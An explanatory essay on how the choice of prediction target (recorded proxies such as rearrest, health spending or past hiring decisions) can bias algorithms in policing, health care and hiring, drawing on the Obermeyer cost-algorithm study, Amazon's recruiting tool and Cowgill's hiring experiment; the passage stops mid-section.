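# Choosing what an algorithm should predict: recorded proxies and intended outcomes in hiring, policing and criminal justice

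## What a prediction target is and how it can mislead

Courts, hospitals, employers and police forces use algorithms to predict how people will fare or behave, and they act on the predictions. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant may see a score for the chance of a new arrest. A hospital may rank patients for a programme of extra care, and an employer may sort applications before anyone reads them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools to inform judges' decisions.

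Developers train each of these algorithms to predict a recorded outcome, called its prediction target or label. This outcome is seldom exactly what the official cares about. Police can record an arrest but not an offence that nobody noticed, and an insurer knows what a patient's care cost but not how ill the patient was. An algorithm can therefore predict its target very well and still mislead the people who use it. When the gap between the recorded outcome and the intended one is wider for some groups than for others, decisions based on the predictions reflect that difference.

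### Learning from labelled examples

Most of these tools come from supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from past cases with known results. The developer starts with a table in which each row is a past case, such as one defendant. Most columns hold features, which are pieces of information that will also be available for future cases, such as age or the number of earlier convictions. One column holds the label, which is the known result. The program adjusts a formula until the features in each row yield a number as close as possible to that row's label. The developer then applies the formula to new people, whose outcomes are not yet known. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the spam filter as an example. People mark old e-mails as spam or not spam, the computer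 finds the phrases and sender addresses associated with spam, and the filter removes new messages that share them.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the result is usually a risk score, an estimate of how often the outcome occurs among people with the same features. Someone sets a cut-off, and officials act on everybody above it. The cut-off may reflect a budget, as Liu and colleagues explain, or a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Developers check the formula by setting aside some rows of the table before training and comparing the predictions with the labels in those rows.

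No step in this procedure checks whether the labels are accurate. Barocas and Selbst (2015) write that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth" in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, which they prepared for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

### Choosing the label

Choosing a label for spam is fairly easy because people roughly agree on which messages are spam, but they disagree about who is a good employee. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who judges employees by punctuality. If poorer people tend to live further from the city centre, traffic jams and late trains will delay them more often, and the label "rarely late" will count against them even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. This problem is older than machine learning. According to *Artificial or intelligent?*, researchers who study the selection of medical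 students have called it "the criterion problem": there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor, and psychologists have often settled for supervisors' ratings.

Let Y be the intended outcome, which the decision-maker wants to know, and let Y' be the proxy outcome, which is recorded in its place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several such pairs, including medical need and the cost of care, reoffending and rearrest, and job performance and supervisors' reviews. Label bias is a systematic difference between Y and Y'. Sometimes Y is a plain fact that goes unseen, such as an undetected burglary. Job performance is harder, because someone would have to define it before even an observer who saw everything could measure it.

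Developers fall back on proxies largely because institutions collect data for their own administration. Liu and colleagues point out that much health care data exists to support insurance billing, which helps explain why widely used tools came to predict patients' costs instead of their illness.

The argument that this choice can itself discriminate goes back to *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which Barocas and Selbst posted as a draft in 2014 and published in the California Law Review in 2016. The paper examines Title VII, the US ban on employment discrimination, and particularly the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice may be unlawful if it falls harder on a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. It treats defining the target as one of several steps at which an algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. In their testimony, Barocas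 and Selbst told the agency that reasonable people can define "good" in many ways and that each definition may help or hurt protected groups to a different degree, so an employer has to weigh those effects from the outset. They doubted that the law would force employers to do so, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts later results at work, and these methods are designed to find such correlations, even where they reflect past prejudice.

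Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company chose a prediction target. One of them spent six months of 2017 with the data science team of a large US e-commerce firm. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first took quality to mean that a dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had, as rough ranges, for about a tenth of the leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 usually sufficed, so the team made that the target. But many people fell in the range 476–525, on either side of the cutoff. The models did little better than a coin flip for them, and the company halted the project. Passi and Barocas call the result a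 "chain of proxies", in which a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get a loan, which stood in for quality. The team made each switch to get around a shortage of data, and never chose between a fairer and a less fair target.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation beyond that one firm when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. Some borrowed a target from earlier projects. One, planning a model for university admissions, proposed to predict a college grade average above 3.0 because other teams had done so. The interviewees often accepted flaws in validity, meaning whether the target measures what it should, to get a simpler or cheaper model. Several were much stricter about accuracy. One used a minimum of 0.7 on a common accuracy measure, the probability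 that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, to decide whether a project should go ahead. A rule like that favours targets that are easy to predict, and it tests only how well the model predicts Y'. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the interviews don't show how common this improvisation is.

### Random error and error that differs between groups

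Every label contains some mistakes, and some matter more than others. Suppose typing errors randomly raise some recorded values and lower others, and cancel out on average for every kind of person. Then the average of Y' among people with given features equals the average of Y, and a model with enough data makes the same predictions it would have made from perfect records.

Random error does more harm when labels are yes-or-no. If a clerk flips one entry in ten at random, in both directions, a true risk of p becomes a recorded risk of 0.1 + 0.8p. A person with a 5% risk then scores 14%, and a person with a 20% risk scores 26%. Their order is unchanged, but both scores are too high. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites Gruber and colleagues (2023), who showed more generally that training on error-prone labels produces systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic.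 Random error can therefore do harm, especially where a cut-off depends on the level of the score, but it does not push one group above another as long as everyone faces the same modest rate of error.

A prediction target can mislead when its errors differ between groups. Such errors can come from human judgement. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own past admissions as the examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently as the earlier selectors had. Errors can also come from equipment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that measuring instruments may perform differently between groups.

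*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses how much of this error reaches the scores of a model that perfectly predicts a biased label, Y + B, where B is the error. Part of the model's bias is the bias it would have had with correct labels. The rest depends on the difference in average error between men and women, and on how strongly applicants' features reveal their sex. If the error depends on sex alone, the rest is the product of these two quantities. Suppose past ratings favoured men by two points. The full two points pass into the scores if the features completely reveal an applicant's sex, but the added gap is zero if they reveal nothing about it, because the model then spreads the error evenly over everyone. Deleting the "sex" column may therefore achieve little, because other columns often reveal an applicant's sex.

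### Two neighbourhoods with the same reoffending rate

Take two neighbourhoods, North and South, each with 1,000 people whom the courts have recently released. In each, 200 people commit one new offence within a year. Police patrol North heavily and detect half of the offences there. In South they detect a quarter. (To keep the sums simple, every detected offence leads to an arrest and nobody innocent is arrested.) The share of real events that end up in the record is the detection rate, and

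rearrest rate = reoffending rate × detection rate.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend (Y) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| People rearrested (Y') | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Risk score from a model of rearrest | 10% | 5% |
| People above a cut-off of 8% | 1,000 | 0 |

No model that uses only the neighbourhood could predict rearrest better than this one. It is also perfectly calibrated to rearrest. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Here the scores also match the rearrest rates exactly, since 10% of people who score 10% are rearrested, and 5% of people who score 5%. But the scores do not match reoffending rates, because 20% of the people at each score reoffend.

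An official reading the scores would conclude that people in North are twice as dangerous. With the cut-off at 8%, the court would detain or supervise everyone from North, including 800 people who will not reoffend, and no one from South, where 200 people will. A rearrest risk of 8% corresponds to a reoffending risk of 16% in North (8 ÷ 0.50) and 32% in South (8 ÷ 0.25), so a person in South has to be twice as likely to reoffend before the court intervenes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also describes COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, as unbiased for rearrest but biased for reoffence.

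Suppose the developer doubts the result and gathers records on another 100,000 people from each neighbourhood. They show about 10,000 rearrests in North and 5,000 in South, and the model passes again. A bigger sample reduces chance error, but chance error was not the problem. The same arrest figures would appear if 20% of people in North and 10% in South reoffended and police detected half the offences in both places, or if the reoffending rates were 10% and 5% and police detected every offence. In both cases, the model's two-to-one comparison would be right. Because the arrest records are identical in these two cases and the original one, the developer cannot tell from the records alone which case is real.

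Testing on held-out rows fails for the same reason, because the same police produced their labels. Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data share their mistakes, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* concludes that with diagnoses and other medical labels, too, observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or a product of biased labels. Finding out requires evidence from outside the record, such as a dedicated study or, under some assumptions, a second proxy with different faults.

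Fairness checks that use the same labels can lead developers to make a system less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on programs that trace the outlines of objects in pictures, where the researchers had clean outlines and could deliberately corrupt those of one subgroup. When accuracy was measured against the corrupted outlines, the gap between subgroups was wrong, and in one condition it was larger than the true gap. A developer who worked to close the measured gap could have widened the real one. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect". Tracing outlines is very different from predicting arrests, but courts have no clean labels with which to run such an experiment.

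Giving the model more information about each person does not always help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view among developers that an extra feature either improves a model or gets ignored. In the example, the neighbourhood feature causes the whole problem. Without it, the model gives everyone 7.5%, which fits the arrests less well but fits the equal reoffending rates better. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes this argument for leaving neighbourhood out. But if people in South really did reoffend less, removing the feature would hide a true difference.

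### Missing outcomes, missing goals and feedback loops

Even accurate labels can be selective, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for people who received a certain decision. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have worked, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the old decision process that people hope to improve. Developers who fill the gaps with zeros count every rejected applicant as a failure, which turns missing labels into biased ones. The gaps are also rarely spread evenly. Guerdan and colleagues note in *Ground(less) Truth* that models of rearrest do worse for groups whom judges have more often denied bail.

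Omitted payoffs are goals that matter to the decision but that the prediction target leaves out. *Artificial or intelligent?* warns that a medical school that selects applicants by their predicted exam results might turn away candidates with other qualities that patients or colleagues would have valued. This could happen even if the exam results were recorded without error.

A feedback loop arises when predictions influence where outcomes get recorded and the next model is trained on those records. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and average crime, to which police give extra attention. They register more crime there than elsewhere, and the figures then seem to justify the attention. In North and South, suppose police respond to the scores by moving patrols, so that detection rises to 60% in North and falls to 15% in South, while residents' behaviour stays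 the same. Rearrest rates become 12% and 3%, and the next model rates people in North as four times as risky as people in South, up from twice.

### Biased features and unrepresentative samples

Label bias is easy to confuse with two other faults in data. The first is bias in the features. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of using "days worked in the past three years" to measure job stability, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. If the label is sound, a developer who compares groups in the held-out data can see that these women do better than the model predicted, but a biased label hides that difference.

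The other fault is a sample that does not resemble the population. Barocas and Selbst observed in their testimony that an employer may have few older staff who excel, and that if their backgrounds differ from those of younger staff, the model will probably undervalue the qualities that distinguish them. More examples can fix this problem, but they cannot fix a biased label. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter from the Coleridge Initiative, explains that a label may be biased even when the sample is representative, as when new arrests stand in for new crimes. North and South had no sampling problem, since the data included every released person.

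Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of unrepresentative samples and biased labels. In seven datasets, they either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or flipped some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, leaving the test data unchanged. They measured how much more often the model recognised truly favourable cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. In a dataset used to predict who earned over $50,000, the gap between men and women began at 8 percentage points. Removing all the women from training raised it to 21 points, as did flipping a fifth of the high-earning women's labels. Flipping all of those labels raised it to 55. With chest X-rays, the gap began at 1 point and rose to 6 when all the women were removed from training, and to 48 when all their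 favourable labels were flipped.

However, flipping labels made no statistically significant difference in the COMPAS data or in a dataset on employment. This fits the multiplication described earlier, because the features in both datasets revealed a person's race only weakly. In six of eight comparisons where a fifth of the favourable labels were wrong, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of training, though most of these differences were within the noise. Adding more people from a neglected group is a standard remedy for unfair models, but it may not help while their labels are wrong.

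These experiments treat each dataset's original labels as the truth, although the COMPAS labels are themselves based on arrests. They therefore measure the harm of adding bias to whatever bias was already there. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) reduce this problem by starting with real datasets that show little discrimination and adding controlled amounts of bias.

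## Predicting health costs in place of health need

Researchers who study label bias often have to add it to the data themselves, because nobody recorded the intended outcome. Records from a large US hospital were a rare exception. They included the cost of each patient's care, which a commercial algorithm was predicting, as well as diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which measure much more closely how ill the patient was. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with both kinds of record, then trained new models to see what a different label would change.

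### The programme and its score

Health systems and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are scarce because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product.

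The features came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background from the records and asked whether the programme would help.

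A hospital would ideally choose patients by how much better each would do with the programme than without it. That effect is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers then use cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested only the use of cost as a proxy for need. If the neediest patients are sometimes too ill for a nurse's help to make much difference, even a perfect measure of need would pick some of the wrong people.

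The sample consisted of primary care patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015 under risk-based contracts, in which the provider bears part of the cost if care runs over budget. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 and 88,080 yearly records respectively. All had insurance (71.2% had commercial plans and the rest had Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for older people), so a lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

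### Accurate for cost, biased for health

The researchers checked the score's calibration. In symbols, a score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E means the average. They ran the test with next year's cost as Y and then with next year's health.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar health costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with later spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

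The algorithm's score greatly understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier clinical studies to calculate that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

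To see how this gap affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated selection without it. Whenever a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, continuing until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the bias, but no working algorithm produced it. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, while a real model must forecast them from the previous year's claims. The researchers' own model of chronic conditions, described below, selected a group that was 26.7% Black.

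### Why equally ill patients cost different amounts

Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also sicker. They had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, against 1.20 for White patients, so they had 58% more conditions but cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Differences in how expensive the conditions are could explain part of that gap, but $1,144 of it remained when the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant.

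The types of spending also differed, with Black patients having lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, though their data cannot distinguish among them. Poorer patients may live further from a clinic, or struggle to get time off work or find child care, even when insurance would pay for the visit. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. The paper cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

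Spending here has the same role as police detection in North and South. A model that predicts spending correctly will understate the illness of the group that receives less care, so predicting cost more accurately would not help. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this mechanism differs from other sources of algorithmic bias and is harder to detect, and that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can spread racial bias on a larger scale.

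The industry's own tests could not have caught the problem. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, because cost is well measured and predicts the use of care. That seems too hard on validity checks. A check that compared illness across racial groups at the same level of spending would have found the problem, and the hospital already had the data to run it.

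### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the sample, without race as a feature, and tested it on the remaining third.

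The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. For example, the patients the total-cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of everyone's costs.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
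| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three found patients who were expensive and ill. The best and worst models were at most 4.4 percentage points apart on any outcome. The Black share of the selected group varied by 12.6 points, nearly doubling from the total-cost model to the chronic-conditions model. A developer comparing the models on overall performance could easily have treated the choice of label as a minor technical matter.

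Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost selected a group that accounted for a smaller share of spending (12.1%, down from 16.5%) but a larger share of chronic conditions (14.8%, up from 10.5%). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the programme's purpose.

### Cost as the payer's own goal

UnitedHealth Group responded that the study's researchers had confirmed that its model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as the Star Tribune reported. That is true, and Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, because the programme exists partly to save money. For an insurer setting next year's budget, spending is the intended outcome, and the same model would have no label bias. The bias appears when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets extra care, since the algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex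 health needs.

Even a payer that cared only about money would have reason to doubt total cost as a label. According to the evidence the paper reviews, care management reduces costs mostly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. It can save little on a patient whose large bill is for planned surgery. The natural label for a payer focused on money is avoidable cost. The model trained to predict it selected a group that was 21.0% Black, more than halfway from the total-cost model's share to the chronic-conditions model's. This comparison does not measure savings. Some patients will keep having emergencies despite a nurse's help, so only an experiment with the programme itself could show which label saves the most.

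Optum, the UnitedHealth business that developed the algorithm, offered another defence in a statement that appears in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. It called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The hospital's enrolment records make this claim testable, because doctors made many of the decisions. If doctors had been correcting the score, the patients who enrolled should have been sicker, and more of them should have been Black, than if patients had been selected by the score alone.

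The doctors had each patient's records and a prompt to use their judgement, but any correction they made was small. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing the same number of people at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health regardless of their cost score would have given 29.2%. These simulations ignore practical matters that also affected enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attended.

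### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A harder objection is that the measure of health, a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, also partly measures access to care, because a condition enters the record only after a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that clinicians' judgement and the resources available to them can influence diagnostic labels, so the labels may differ between populations even where disease does not. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to strokes, but they mark people who use a lot of health care and are therefore more likely to have a stroke diagnosed when they suffer one.

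In the care-management study, this problem probably makes the reported gap too small. If Black patients get less care, doctors will miss more of their illnesses, and the true difference at the 97th percentile will be larger than 26.3%. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), which gives some support to this. But they made more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19), which may have added some conditions to their records.

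The blood tests and blood pressure readings offer a better check because they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) explain when such measurements can show that a score is biased. Suppose that blood pressure does not vary with race among people who are equally ill. If Black and White patients with the same score then have different blood pressure, they must also differ in how ill they are, so the score is biased as a measure of illness. Equal blood pressure would not prove equal illness, because a noisy measurement can hide a real difference. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that fitting a biased label more closely can do harm. For example, separate cost models for Black and White patients could capture the spending gap more fully and reproduce it in the scores.

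Blood test results exist only for patients who were tested. If doctors ordered tests for Black patients only when an illness was advanced, the averages would exaggerate the racial difference in health. This is less of a concern for blood pressure, which clinics measure routinely. Because diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure all show a difference in the same direction, it is hard to attribute the whole result to faulty records.

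The objection applies more strongly to the proposed remedy of training the model on diagnoses. That model would still miss a person who never sees a doctor, because that person has no recorded costs or diagnoses. Everyone in this sample had insurance and primary care. Among people without either, a count of recorded conditions could be a poor label for health.

### Asking patients about their pain

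Asking patients is one way to avoid relying on the doctor's record. Mullainathan (2021), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, discusses the cost algorithm alongside a study of knee osteoarthritis that he and Obermeyer both worked on. Black patients report more knee pain than others, even when their X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The usual explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress or poor access to painkillers. Another possibility is that the X-ray grades miss some causes of pain, since radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations.

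Most medical algorithms for X-rays learn to reproduce the doctor's grade. Mullainathan calls this automation and points out that it also automates the doctor's errors. The knee study instead used the patients' own pain scores as the label. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 others. The images were its only input.

Black patients in the test group reported pain 10.6 points worse, on a scale with a standard deviation of 16.2. The gap shrank by only 9%, to 9.7 points, among patients with the same radiologist's grade, but by 43%, to 6.1 points, among patients with the same network score. Much of the unexplained pain therefore corresponded to visible features of the knee that were not captured by the grading scale.

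Reported pain is also an imperfect label, since stress and painkillers affect it. The network could learn those influences only if the X-ray revealed them or revealed who the patient was. The researchers checked whether the network was merely recognising race or income, and found that it predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial and socioeconomic groups. The improvement also depended on training the network on Black patients, whom the old label had served badly. When the researchers removed all of them from the training sample, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large mixed samples.

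The choice could affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and severe damage. If damage were measured with the network instead of the grade, and the total number of knees counted as severe stayed the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would double, from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the extra patients would benefit. They also could not say which features of the knee the network used. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

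### What the developer and regulators did

After analyzing the cost algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted its manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the features, sample and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is the strongest evidence in the case that a developer can repair such a tool by changing what it predicts, without using special fairness techniques or dropping cost altogether. But this was an experiment, and the paper describes putting the improvements into the product as a goal for a future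 round of development.

Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the paper, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the letter relied on a state ban on insurers using discriminatory algorithms, and that each violation could bring a fine of up to $1,000. The demand covered "racially disparate impacts" as well as reliance on racial bias. That wording matters for label bias because a company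 could otherwise answer that its algorithm never used race.

Researchers have since made the case a standard test for new methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to examine which features a developer should leave out. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses the same three labels to test AEquity, a tool that looks for biased labels by comparing how readily an algorithm learns from each group's data. The test used a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, or about 3% of the available data. The paper concludes that a sample of that size is enough to identify the least biased of the three labels, so a hospital could run the check before training a full model.

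## Screening job applicants on past hiring decisions

The hospital in the cost study could check its algorithm against blood tests, but an employer has no comparable measure for the applicants it rejected. Many developers train on the employer's own decisions, which are fully recorded. A model trained to predict who was interviewed learns to predict recruiters' choices, including any that came from habit or prejudice.

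*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common labels. Some vendors predict whether the recruiter chose to interview the applicant, which is recorded for everyone who applied. Others predict whether the firm hired the applicant, and enter a zero for anyone it didn't interview. Neither label separates the recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision. A third option is to train only on applicants who were interviewed and predict whether the firm hired them. This label no longer includes the decision of the recruiter who read the résumé, but it still depends on the interviewers' judgment.

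### Amazon's recruiting tool

Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team at Amazon had spent several years building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had found that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team, and to those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for these terms but could not rule out that the models would penalize other terms in the same way, and Amazon later disbanded the team.

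Accounts differ on whether anyone used the ratings. Li and colleagues say that Amazon used the tool. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, while people who spoke to Reuters said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

The Reuters report did not specify the label. Many retellings assume that the models learned from Amazon's hiring decisions, which is plausible. If so, the penalty on "women's" suggests that recruiters had chosen applicants with that word on their résumés less often than others with similar résumés. A shortage of female applicants would not produce the penalty by itself, since a firm can hire the same share of women as of men even when few women apply. But if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to those already on file, a mostly male set of past résumés would be enough to produce it. A different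 label might have fixed a model trained on biased decisions, but a model that scored resemblance had no measure of success and would have needed one.

### How inconsistent recruiters can help

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) argues that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can remove some of the bias if the people who made the decisions were inconsistent enough. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) gives the theoretical model behind this argument in more detail.

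A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. Type 1 applicants pass the interview with probability p₁, and Type 0 applicants with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter prefers Type 0 for reasons unrelated to quality, but passing moods and other accidents sometimes tip the choice towards Type 1. Let q be the share of choices that go to Type 1, which is at most half. The firm's dataset has a 1 for everyone who received an offer and a 0 for everyone else, including people who never had an interview. The average labels are then

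Type 1: q × p₁

Type 0: (1 − q) × p₀

The algorithm always picks the type with the higher average. It therefore picks the better applicants only if

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose 60% of Type 1 applicants and 30% of Type 0 applicants would pass. The algorithm then corrects the bias only if the recruiter chooses Type 1 more than a third of the time. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other rows apply the same numbers to the other two labels. Each cell lists the average label for Type 1, the average label for Type 0, and the type the algorithm picks.

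| Label | Recruiter chooses Type 1 20% of the time | Recruiter chooses Type 1 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 20% and 80%: Type 0 | 40% and 60%: Type 0 |
| Received an offer, with zeros for everyone not interviewed | 12% and 24%: Type 0 | 24% and 18%: Type 1 |
| Received an offer, interviewed applicants only | 60% and 30%: Type 1 | 60% and 30%: Type 1 |

With the middle label and a recruiter who chooses Type 1 applicants 20% of the time, the algorithm lowers the interview pass rate from 36% to 30%. The recruiter does better because a few good Type 1 applicants get through by accident, and the algorithm doesn't choose them. If the recruiter chooses Type 1 applicants 40% of the time, the algorithm raises the pass rate from 42% to 60%. It still underestimates Type 1 applicants, whose average label is only a third higher than that of Type 0 applicants, although they pass twice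 as often. Cowgill shows that this remaining bias disappears only if recruiters choose at random, which no real firm does.

The more a prejudice worsens hiring decisions, the less inconsistency it takes to correct it. If only 10% of Type 0 applicants would pass, the recruiter needs to choose Type 1 just over 14% of the time. Inconsistent decisions are also hard to predict, so the models that could reduce bias the most tend to fit past decisions poorly. A developer who insists on a minimum accuracy, as some data scientists in the interview study did, could reject those models.

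The recruiters' inconsistency has to be random. If they chose Type 1 applicants only when they noticed a strength missing from the data, the algorithm would overrate the other Type 1 applicants. Bias among interviewers is a separate problem. If interviewers in the example unfairly fail more than half of the Type 1 applicants who deserve to pass, the recorded pass rate for Type 1 drops below 30%, and the algorithm picks Type 0 under all three labels, however inconsistent the recruiters are.

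### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested the idea at a large company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, counting everyone else as unsuccessful. Receiving an offer is the label in the middle row of the table. The features came from applicants' résumés and covered education, work history, listed skills and the words they used.

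The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A computer then randomly assigned each of the 800, with equal odds, either to receive an interview automatically or to go through the company's human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The screeners chose about half of the approved applicants who came to them. The automatic interviews raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20% had withdrawn. Comparing the two halves shows how people did whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected:

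pass rate = extra offers ÷ extra interviews.

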